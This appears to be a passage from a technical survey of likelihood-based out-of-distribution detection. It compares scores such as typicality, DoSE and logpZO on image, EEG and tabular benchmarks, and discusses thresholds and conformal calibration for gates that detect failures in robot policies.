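Blurred images are simpler than a model's training data and noisy images are more complex, so a single model can be tested on both. In *The Signal in the Noise*, the raw likelihood, typicality and DoSE all detected Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10 images perfectly, so a benchmark that used only this noise would have rated them equal. On Gaussian blur, the raw likelihood scored only 0.20, typicality 0.68 and DoSE 0.82. Averaged over all 19 kinds of damage, the raw likelihood scored 0.59, typicality 0.69 and DoSE 0.78.

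Tuning can hide such failures. Kamkari and colleagues multiplied the complexity and ratio terms by an adjustable weight and tried many values. Weights that improved results on the pairs where the likelihood fails worsened them on the reversed pairs. The table uses the best weights they found, which favours both scores, yet both still did worse than the raw likelihood when the model was trained on SVHN. Artificial unfamiliar data does not reliably solve the problem. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that detectors trained on altered copies of familiar inputs fail on some real unfamiliar datasets.

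Results also depend on which images supply the familiar scores. Taking these scores from training images inflated some of Serrà and colleagues' results, but using training images only to set a score's reference values has much less effect. In *The Signal in the Noise*, setting those values with validation images instead changed the AUROCs of typicality and DoSE by at most 0.013. Images generated by the model are a poor substitute for real familiar images. With Kamkari and colleagues' FashionMNIST flow, the complexity correction distinguished MNIST digits from real clothes with an AUROC of 0.939, but from generated clothes with an AUROC of only 0.044.

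Copied results can make a comparison unfair, and the copying may not be obvious. In Li, Wang and colleagues' table, the AUROCs for the hierarchical VAE score on the two standard pairs are identical to those its inventors published. If they were copied, they come from different models than the other figures in the table.

Confidence intervals can also give a false sense of precision. *The Signal in the Noise* gives a 95% interval of 0.785 to 0.796 for typicality on SVHN, based on resampling the test images for one trained model. This interval leaves out variation between training runs, which can be much larger. For example, results on SVHN for Ren and colleagues' ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.13 between runs. Morningstar and colleagues trained each model five times, as did Li, Wang and colleagues.

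A detector with a good AUROC can still make errors at the threshold a user would choose. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test in *The Signal in the Noise*, the images with the highest novelty scores under the typicality test were all CIFAR-10 photographs, many with plain backgrounds, so a strict threshold would flag these before any house number from SVHN.

Newer diffusion-based detectors often score higher, but some are much slower than others. Over Javid and colleagues' twelve pairs, DoSE, WAIC and typicality averaged between 0.693 and 0.701, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore and 0.897 for their own method, DUO. On one GPU, processing one image at a time, EigenScore took 9.5 seconds per image and DUO took 0.28. LMD, which masks parts of an image and fills them in, took 191 seconds. DiffPath needs only 10 network evaluations to DUO's 197, but it took about the same time, 0.29 seconds, because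 it must run them in order while DUO can run most of its evaluations in parallel.

### A benchmark on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, compared scores on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments from 19 electrodes, and a separate classifier to label segments as normal or abnormal. They made unfamiliar inputs by altering the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as using the wrong sampling rate or mixing up the electrodes. Each unfamiliar segment therefore has a familiar counterpart that differs only in the alteration.

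The table gives AUROCs for recordings from Temple University Hospital. The latent tests come from *The Signal in the Noise* and check whether a flow's latent point looks like Gaussian noise. Classifier confidence is the highest class probability, and low values count as novel. Feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the classifier's internal features lie from those of the nearest class, adjusted for how the features normally vary.

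| Alteration | Raw likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Latent tests | Classifier confidence | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 | 0.383 | 0.654 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 | 0.526 | 0.775 |
| Voltages measured between neighbouring electrodes | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.752 | 0.786 |
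| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 | 0.446 | 0.285 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.511 | 0.541 |

The 2018 reversal appears here too. A higher sampling rate or weaker high frequencies make the signal look smoother, and the model gives smoother signals higher likelihoods. Completely flat segments get the highest. Typicality corrects the reversal but does worse than the raw likelihood on shuffled channels, because it also gives high novelty scores to familiar recordings with unusually high likelihoods.

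On these recordings, DoSE did about as well as typicality. On a second collection, from Chung-Ang University Hospital, DoSE did much better, with an AUROC of 0.982 against typicality's 0.819 on shuffled channels, and 0.943 against 0.700 when frequencies above 30 Hz were weakened. The researchers used the same kind of density model and the same alterations for both collections, so the benefit of DoSE's extra statistics depends on the familiar data.

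Mild alterations were much harder to detect. At a sampling rate of 125 Hz, typicality and DoSE scored 0.559 and 0.556 on the Temple recordings, while the latent tests scored 0.947. The benchmark is independent for typicality and DoSE, but the latent tests still need an independent trial because Bomatter and Gouk are two of their three inventors.

Most scores improved with more training data, and recordings from more people helped more than extra segments from the same people. But with more data, the raw likelihood got worse at detecting recordings with the wrong sampling rate.

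Data from a different source may still look familiar to a model. With models trained on the Temple recordings, DoSE and the latent tests hardly distinguished Chung-Ang recordings from Temple ones, with AUROCs below 0.55. In the reverse direction, they reached 0.703 and 0.740. Bomatter and Gouk note that this difference would make sense if the Temple collection covered most of the variety in the Chung-Ang one. Counting every Chung-Ang recording as unfamiliar would then penalise a detector for correctly treating some of them as familiar.

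### Comparison with classifier-based detectors

In the EEG benchmark, typicality and DoSE beat the feature distance on all five alterations in the table except shuffled channels. Classifier confidence and three refinements of it were near chance on most alterations.

Confidence did help predict the classifier's mistakes on familiar recordings. The classifier labelled 80.5% of the unaltered segments correctly. When the researchers added an equal number of segments with a 200 Hz sampling rate, accuracy fell to 67.5%, so it must have been about 54.5% on the altered segments, little better than guessing. The table shows the results when the system declined to label some inputs.

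| Inputs rejected | Accuracy, unaltered only | Accuracy, mixture | Share of mixture accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Flagged by the latent tests | 80.8% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| Low classifier confidence | 83.8% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| Either | 84.1% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

The latent tests accepted 98.5% of the unaltered segments, which make up half the mixture, so they must have accepted only about 0.5% of the altered ones. The researchers set the threshold using only familiar data, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and the actual rate was 1.5%.

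Classifier-based detectors do much better on standard image benchmarks, where the best of them beat even likelihoods computed from the same classifier's features. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that this is partly because image leaderboards often let methods train on extra unfamiliar data, and partly because the unfamiliar images in these benchmarks mostly show new kinds of object. A network that learns to tell objects apart is likely to have features that help with new objects, but those features are less likely to capture a change of sampling rate or filter.

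## Using a corrected score to decide when an agent should stop or ask

A novelty score can control an agent through a *gate*, a rule that lets the agent act only while the score is on the permitted side of a threshold. Benchmarks measure how well a score ranks single inputs, but a gate has to work over a whole episode, meaning one full attempt at a task. A false alarm interrupts an episode that would have gone well, and a missed alarm lets the agent continue when it should stop or ask.

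Building a gate takes five steps.

1. Choose what the density covers: raw pixels, learned features, a vector of state readings such as joint angles, or observations together with actions.
2. Choose a score to compute from that density.
3. Set the threshold using held-out episodes that went well.
4. Decide what the agent does on an alarm. It might stop, switch to a simpler controller or ask a person.
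5. Test the gate on whole episodes, including unfamiliar ones that end well and familiar ones that fail.

### Detection at a usable false-alarm rate

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a gate uses only one, usually with a low false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both Gaussian with the same variance, and their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

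AUROC = Φ(d/√2)  detection rate = Φ(d − t)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and t is how many standard deviations the threshold is above the mean score of familiar inputs. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, t is 2.33. For example, with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the complexity correction detected traffic signs with an AUROC of 0.931, which corresponds to d = 2.10. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is then Φ(−0.23), or about 41%.

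| AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.931 | 41% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

The same formula applies to a language model that should decline requests outside its field. The ratio of pretrained to finetuned likelihoods detected out-of-scope requests to a digital assistant with an AUROC of 0.917. If the scores are Gaussian, as the formula assumes, this corresponds to detecting only 36% of those requests at a 1% false alarm rate. Real scores are seldom Gaussian, so detection at a strict threshold can be worse than the figures in the table, as it was for the typicality test on house numbers.

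A high false discovery rate is also a problem for gates. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a gate that flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones is correct in only about 9% of its alarms.

Such a gate may still be worth having. Each correct alarm comes with about 10.5 false ones, so the gate interrupts the agent about 11.5 times for each input it correctly flags. If interrupting the agent always prevents the harm, the gate is worthwhile when a missed input does more than 11.5 times as much harm as an interruption. This could easily be true if the interruption is a quick question to an operator, but it might not be if the agent has to abandon a delicate task halfway.

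### Thresholds for whole episodes

False alarms accumulate over an episode. A gate with a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 500 independent steps would interrupt more than 99% of normal episodes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Keeping this share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per step. At that rate, even a score with an AUROC of 0.99 would detect only about a third of unfamiliar inputs at any one step, under the Gaussian assumption.

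Consecutive video frames are correlated, which concentrates false flags in fewer episodes without changing the average of five per episode. If the score changes only once every 50 frames, an episode has ten independent chances of a false alarm, and the gate interrupts 9.6% of normal episodes. If the score never changes within an episode, the gate interrupts only 1% of normal episodes but flags every step in them. Correlation also limits detection, because a gate that misses one unfamiliar frame will probably miss the next.

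The per-step rate therefore does not determine how many episodes a gate will interrupt. Setting the threshold with a bootstrap of independently drawn inputs, as in the batch typicality test, doesn't help, because it ignores the correlation. A method called *conformal prediction* avoids the problem by treating each episode as a single data point. Let the agent complete N familiar episodes, record the highest score in each, and sort these maxima. For a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the maximum at position

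k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With N = 19 and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. If the next familiar episode comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most one in twenty. The guarantee holds however strongly the frames within an episode are correlated. A target of 1% requires at least 99 episodes.

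The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. The true rate for a particular threshold is above 10% if all 19 maxima fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. About one gate in seven would therefore have at least twice the intended false-alarm rate.

A constant threshold can be too lenient at moments when scores are normally low. One alternative that keeps the guarantee is a band that follows the average score over the task, with a margin based on the largest deviation in each held-out episode. Setting a separate quantile for each time step is simpler, but it loses the guarantee because every step adds another chance of a false alarm.

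Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared these thresholds on five robot tasks. Their detector, FIPER, uses two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the observations are, using the error of a network trained on familiar data to imitate a fixed random network. The other measures how uncertain the robot's planned actions are. Neither score is a density. In the table, the detection rate is the share of failed episodes flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes flagged.

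| Threshold | Detection, both scores must exceed it | False alarms | Detection, either score is enough | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |
| Separate quantile per step | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |

The target false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10%, so the actual rates were too high even for the two thresholds with a guarantee. The guarantee covers only episodes like those used for calibration, and many test episodes took place in altered settings, such as ones with blocks of a different size. Requiring both scores to signal an alarm cannot produce more false alarms than either score alone. Accepting an alarm from either can produce as many as the two scores combined, a risk that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also notes for its own pair of detectors.

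Adding up the scores from the most recent steps also reduces false alarms. Gates that tested each step on its own, with a separate quantile per step, flagged most of the successful episodes. Summing over a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Summing over the entire episode gave a less useful warning, because the total mainly reflected the greater length of failing episodes.

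### State vectors and learned features

The 2018 reversal makes raw pixels a risky choice for a gate, but many agents also have a short list of state readings that the gate could score instead. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested the plain likelihood from NICE, an early flow whose volume term is the same for every input, on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where eight of the other 13 methods did too. The plain likelihood also beat the typicality test, so the correction made detection worse in this setting.

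They give two reasons why the reversal is rare in tables. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions. As an invented example, suppose each value in an unfamiliar input raises its log-likelihood relative to a familiar one by 0.1 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the values are independent. With D values, the average advantage is 0.1D, but the standard deviation is only √D. If the differences are Gaussian, the AUROC is 0.38 with ten values, 0.16 with 100, and practically zero with the 3,072 values of a small colour image.

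An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this. They converted images into approximately independent components and trained flows on different numbers of them. When a flow was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, reducing the components from 1,024 to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349. When the datasets were swapped, a case where the likelihood works, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862. Using fewer components therefore weakened the reversal without removing it, and also weakened correct detection.

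The second reason is that columns in a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. The researchers estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension and divided it by the number of values in each image or row. This ratio was below 2% for four standard image collections, but between 39% and 81% for four example tables.

These results favour state-vector gates, with some reservations. The researchers chose each method's settings for the best average AUROC across the same 47 datasets, so the figures are somewhat inflated. They also tested separate records rather than an agent's readings over time. Consecutive readings from a moving arm would be strongly correlated, more like pixels than the columns of a typical table. A state vector also contains only what the agent measures, and an arm that reaches smoothly for the wrong object has ordinary joint angles.

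Kim and colleagues also tested learned features from ten image and text datasets. The flow outperformed six neural-network detectors on nine of them, but avoiding the reversal did not guarantee useful detection. Its AUROC ranged from 0.953 for CIFAR-10 features to 0.501, about chance, for features of film reviews.

### Density gates on robots

The most direct evidence about density scores in agents comes from *imitation learning*, which trains a robot's policy (the network that chooses its actions) to copy human demonstrations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a flow to the policy's observations, which combine image features with the robot's own state. Each observation has 274 to 6,732 values, depending on the task.

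Their preferred score, logpZO, measures how far an observation lands from the centre of the latent space. A flow-matching network f estimates the straight path from an observation O to its noise Z, so one evaluation of the network is enough:

Z = O + f(O)  score = ‖Z‖²

The score takes about 0.04 seconds to compute. It is the latent part of the log-likelihood without the volume term, which is much harder to calculate. It therefore differs from the raw likelihood, but it includes none of the usual corrections. It flags only large distances, so an observation too close to the centre would pass.

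Xu and colleagues set a band with a 5% target for false alarms and report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful episodes that raise no alarm, for which chance is 50%. The best of the several scores they tried in each setting averaged about 76% on simulated tasks and 74% on two physical tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. logpZO was most often the best, but a user choosing one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy than these averages.

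Across FIPER's five tasks, logpZO averaged 69% balanced accuracy, ranging from 55% for pushing a T-shaped object to 92% for pushing a chair. FIPER itself averaged 78%. Römer, Kobras and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that gave each method its best overall result on these tasks, so both averages benefit from tuning on the test failures.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to what the density covers. They compressed each camera image to 2,048 numbers and trained a flow to model the image four steps ahead, given four past images and the four actions the policy had commanded in between. To score the actual later image, they ran it backwards through this flow and took the squared length of the resulting noise. An image that looks ordinary by itself can therefore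 score as unfamiliar if it does not follow from what the robot was doing.

The researchers tested this score on 320 failed and 80 successful episodes of four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a physical robot. They set the threshold at the highest score in 19 successful episodes. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the new score detected 95.6% of failures and logpZO detected 61.9%, each with two false alarms in 80 episodes (2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 8.7%). Over four training runs, the new score detected an average of 93.4% of failures, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.7%. It detected 98.7% of the failures that the researchers induced and 87.8% of the policy's natural failures.

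Using the density was important, because the same trained flow's error in predicting the later image detected only 19.7% of failures. One likely reason is that several outcomes can be normal, and the error from a single prediction penalises all but one of them. The spread of the flow's predictions detected 4.1% of failures, since it does not depend on what actually happened.

The camera's position affected detection as much as the choice of score did. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the new score's detection rate was only 46.2%, about the same as logpZO's 47.2%.

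*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) tested logpZO with larger policies that can follow language instructions for many tasks. The average balanced accuracy of logpZO was 64%. The table below summarises the results for density scores, with "Not given" where only balanced accuracy is available.

| Work and score | Threshold | Detection | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
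|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, best score in each setting | Band, 5% target | Not given | Not given | 76% simulated, 74% physical |
| Römer, Kobras and colleagues, logpZO | Type and window chosen on the test tasks | Not given | Not given | 69% |
| Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, logpZO | Conformal, 10 or 20 successful episodes per task | About 70% | 42% | 64% |
| Huang and colleagues, logpZO, wrist camera | Highest of 19 episodes | 61.9% | 2.5% | 80% |
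| Huang and colleagues, action-conditioned score, wrist camera | Highest of 19 episodes | 95.6% | 2.5% | 97% |

The 70% is the detection rate implied by the other two figures in its row, assuming that all three average over the same tasks.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

Most of these alarms came during or after the mistake. In Xu and colleagues' examples, logpZO jumped when a part slipped out of the gripper or when two arms dropped a hammer. Its alarms usually came before a successful attempt would have finished, so they could save time but could not have prevented the drops.

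Huang and colleagues measured the delay directly by replaying the recorded episodes. On average, their score raised the alarm 0.98 seconds after the failure began, enough time for about ten more actions at the physical robot's ten commands per second. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the cameras and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar place. They did not count alarms raised before a failure began as detections.

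In the FIPER tests, logpZO's correct alarms came, on average, 35% of the way through the maximum episode length. Many of these episodes count as failures only because time runs out, so an alarm can come well before the official failure but after the mistake that caused it.

The researchers had to let each episode run to its end to know whether an alarm was correct, so the accuracy figures do not show what would happen if the robot stopped. Stopping might leave a needle half inserted or a cup in mid-air, and Huang and colleagues say their method does not yet address recovery. Testing a complete gate would mean running the same tasks with and without it, then comparing successes, damage and requests for help.

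### Unfamiliar but harmless

A gate based on novelty makes two kinds of error that a better density model cannot fix. The first is stopping the agent in a new situation it can handle. The table below shows how large this error can be in the FIPER test episodes. It gives the balanced accuracy a perfect novelty detector would have in predicting failure if it flagged every episode in an altered setting and no others.

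| Task | Familiar episodes, success rate | Altered episodes, success rate | Perfect novelty detector | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 100, 89% | 300, 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Stacking blocks | 200, 60% | 600, 36% | 59% | 69% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 150, 40% | 150, 29% | 56% | 55% |

In the sorting task, the perfect detector would flag 129 of the 140 failures, but it would also flag 171 of the 260 successes. On two tasks, logpZO did slightly better than that detector, probably because its flow was trained on successful episodes. A failing robot often ends up in situations that never occur in successful ones, even if the episode began normally.

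Xu and colleagues had the same problem on physical robots. They set thresholds using successful episodes in the usual setting, then crumpled the towel and added a blue spatula, or replaced the cleaning towel with a green one. In some of these conditions, most scores flagged nearly every successful episode. They note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so an alarm was sometimes reasonable. Recalibrating on successful episodes from the new setting helped, but this requires someone to know about the change and collect those episodes beforehand.

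A medical system cannot refuse unfamiliar inputs as freely. Bomatter and Gouk point out that differences between patients can shift the data on their own, but that a model that only accepted patients from its training set would be useless.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues reduced these errors by measuring disagreement about actions instead of the novelty of observations. They finetuned two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders. Each copy generates an action by following a velocity field from noise, and the researchers compared the two fields along the way. Under certain conditions, the KL divergence between the copies' action distributions is

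KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

where s runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (the finished action), u₁ and u₂ are the velocities, and the average is over the points that the first copy passes through. If a new piece of fruit on the table does not affect what either copy does, the score stays low.

This score let 81% of successful episodes pass, compared with 58% for logpZO, and its balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64%. These figures imply that it detected about 63% of failures, slightly fewer than logpZO's 70%, so its advantage came from fewer false alarms. Running the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each decision, so each decision took about 1.5 times as long. Four copies raised the balanced accuracy on physical tasks from 73% to 78%, but made each decision take 2.5 times as long.

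Unlike WAIC, which compares densities, this ensemble compares actions, and two policies can agree on an action in a scene that neither has seen.

### Familiar-looking failures

The second kind of error is letting the agent continue when the situation looks familiar but the policy fails. Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera results show which failures a density over single observations misses.

| Failure | Detected by logpZO | Detected by the action-conditioned score |
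|---|---|---|
| Blood on the cameras | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Needle starts in an unfamiliar place | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Shunt (a small tube) misaligned | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Robot's motion does not match its commands | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle slips in the gripper | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ring slips in the gripper | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gripper drifts sideways with the ring | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
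| Camera image freezes | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

logpZO detected every failure that changed the look of the scene, but few that only changed how the scene developed. A frozen camera is the clearest case. Every frame it sends is a genuine image from a normal episode, so no score based on single images could reliably flag it. The action-conditioned score can, because the picture should have changed when the robot moved. Without the commanded actions, the same type of model detected only two of the ten frozen cameras, and its overall detection rate fell from 95.6% to 83.4%. For a fault this simple, Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check may be enough.

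A score conditioned on the recent past can miss a situation that is abnormal from the start, perhaps because each new image follows naturally from the abnormal ones before it. With the fixed camera, the action-conditioned score detected only three of the 20 episodes in which the needle started in an unfamiliar place, while logpZO detected 19. Flagging an episode when either score exceeded its threshold raised the detection rate with the fixed camera from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no increase in false alarms on the 80 successful episodes.

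Some failures involve no abnormal change. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes robots that consistently take actions that do not solve the task, so a measure of erratic behaviour does not flag them. The proposed monitor, Sentinel, detects these failures by using a vision-language model to judge from images whether the task is progressing. Comparing two copies of a policy could also miss such a failure, because both could choose the same useless action.

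A classifier can also fail on familiar inputs that are ambiguous, which is why adding a confidence check to the latent tests improved accuracy on the brain recordings in Bomatter and Gouk's study.

### Corrections not yet tested as gates

None of these four robot studies tested a likelihood ratio, a complexity correction, the typicality test, DoSE or WAIC. The evidence about density gates therefore comes almost entirely from one simplified score, logpZO, and its action-conditioned version. Bomatter and Gouk's brain-recording experiment comes closer to testing a corrected score, because it used the latent tests to decide when a classifier should abstain. But it used recorded segments, and the classifier's output did not affect its next input.

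Newer corrections have the same gap. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* mentions manufacturing and medicine as reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs, but its results come only from ten pairs of image collections. Success on such pairs is little evidence that a corrected score would help a robot that drops a ring in a familiar room.

Several corrections would be fairly easy to try on recorded robot episodes, because Xu and colleagues' flow can already produce both the full log-likelihood and its latent part. The typicality test needs only the full log-likelihood, and DoSE could combine the two with the volume term. A two-sided test could also detect observations that land too close to the centre of the latent space, though it would still miss a frozen camera.
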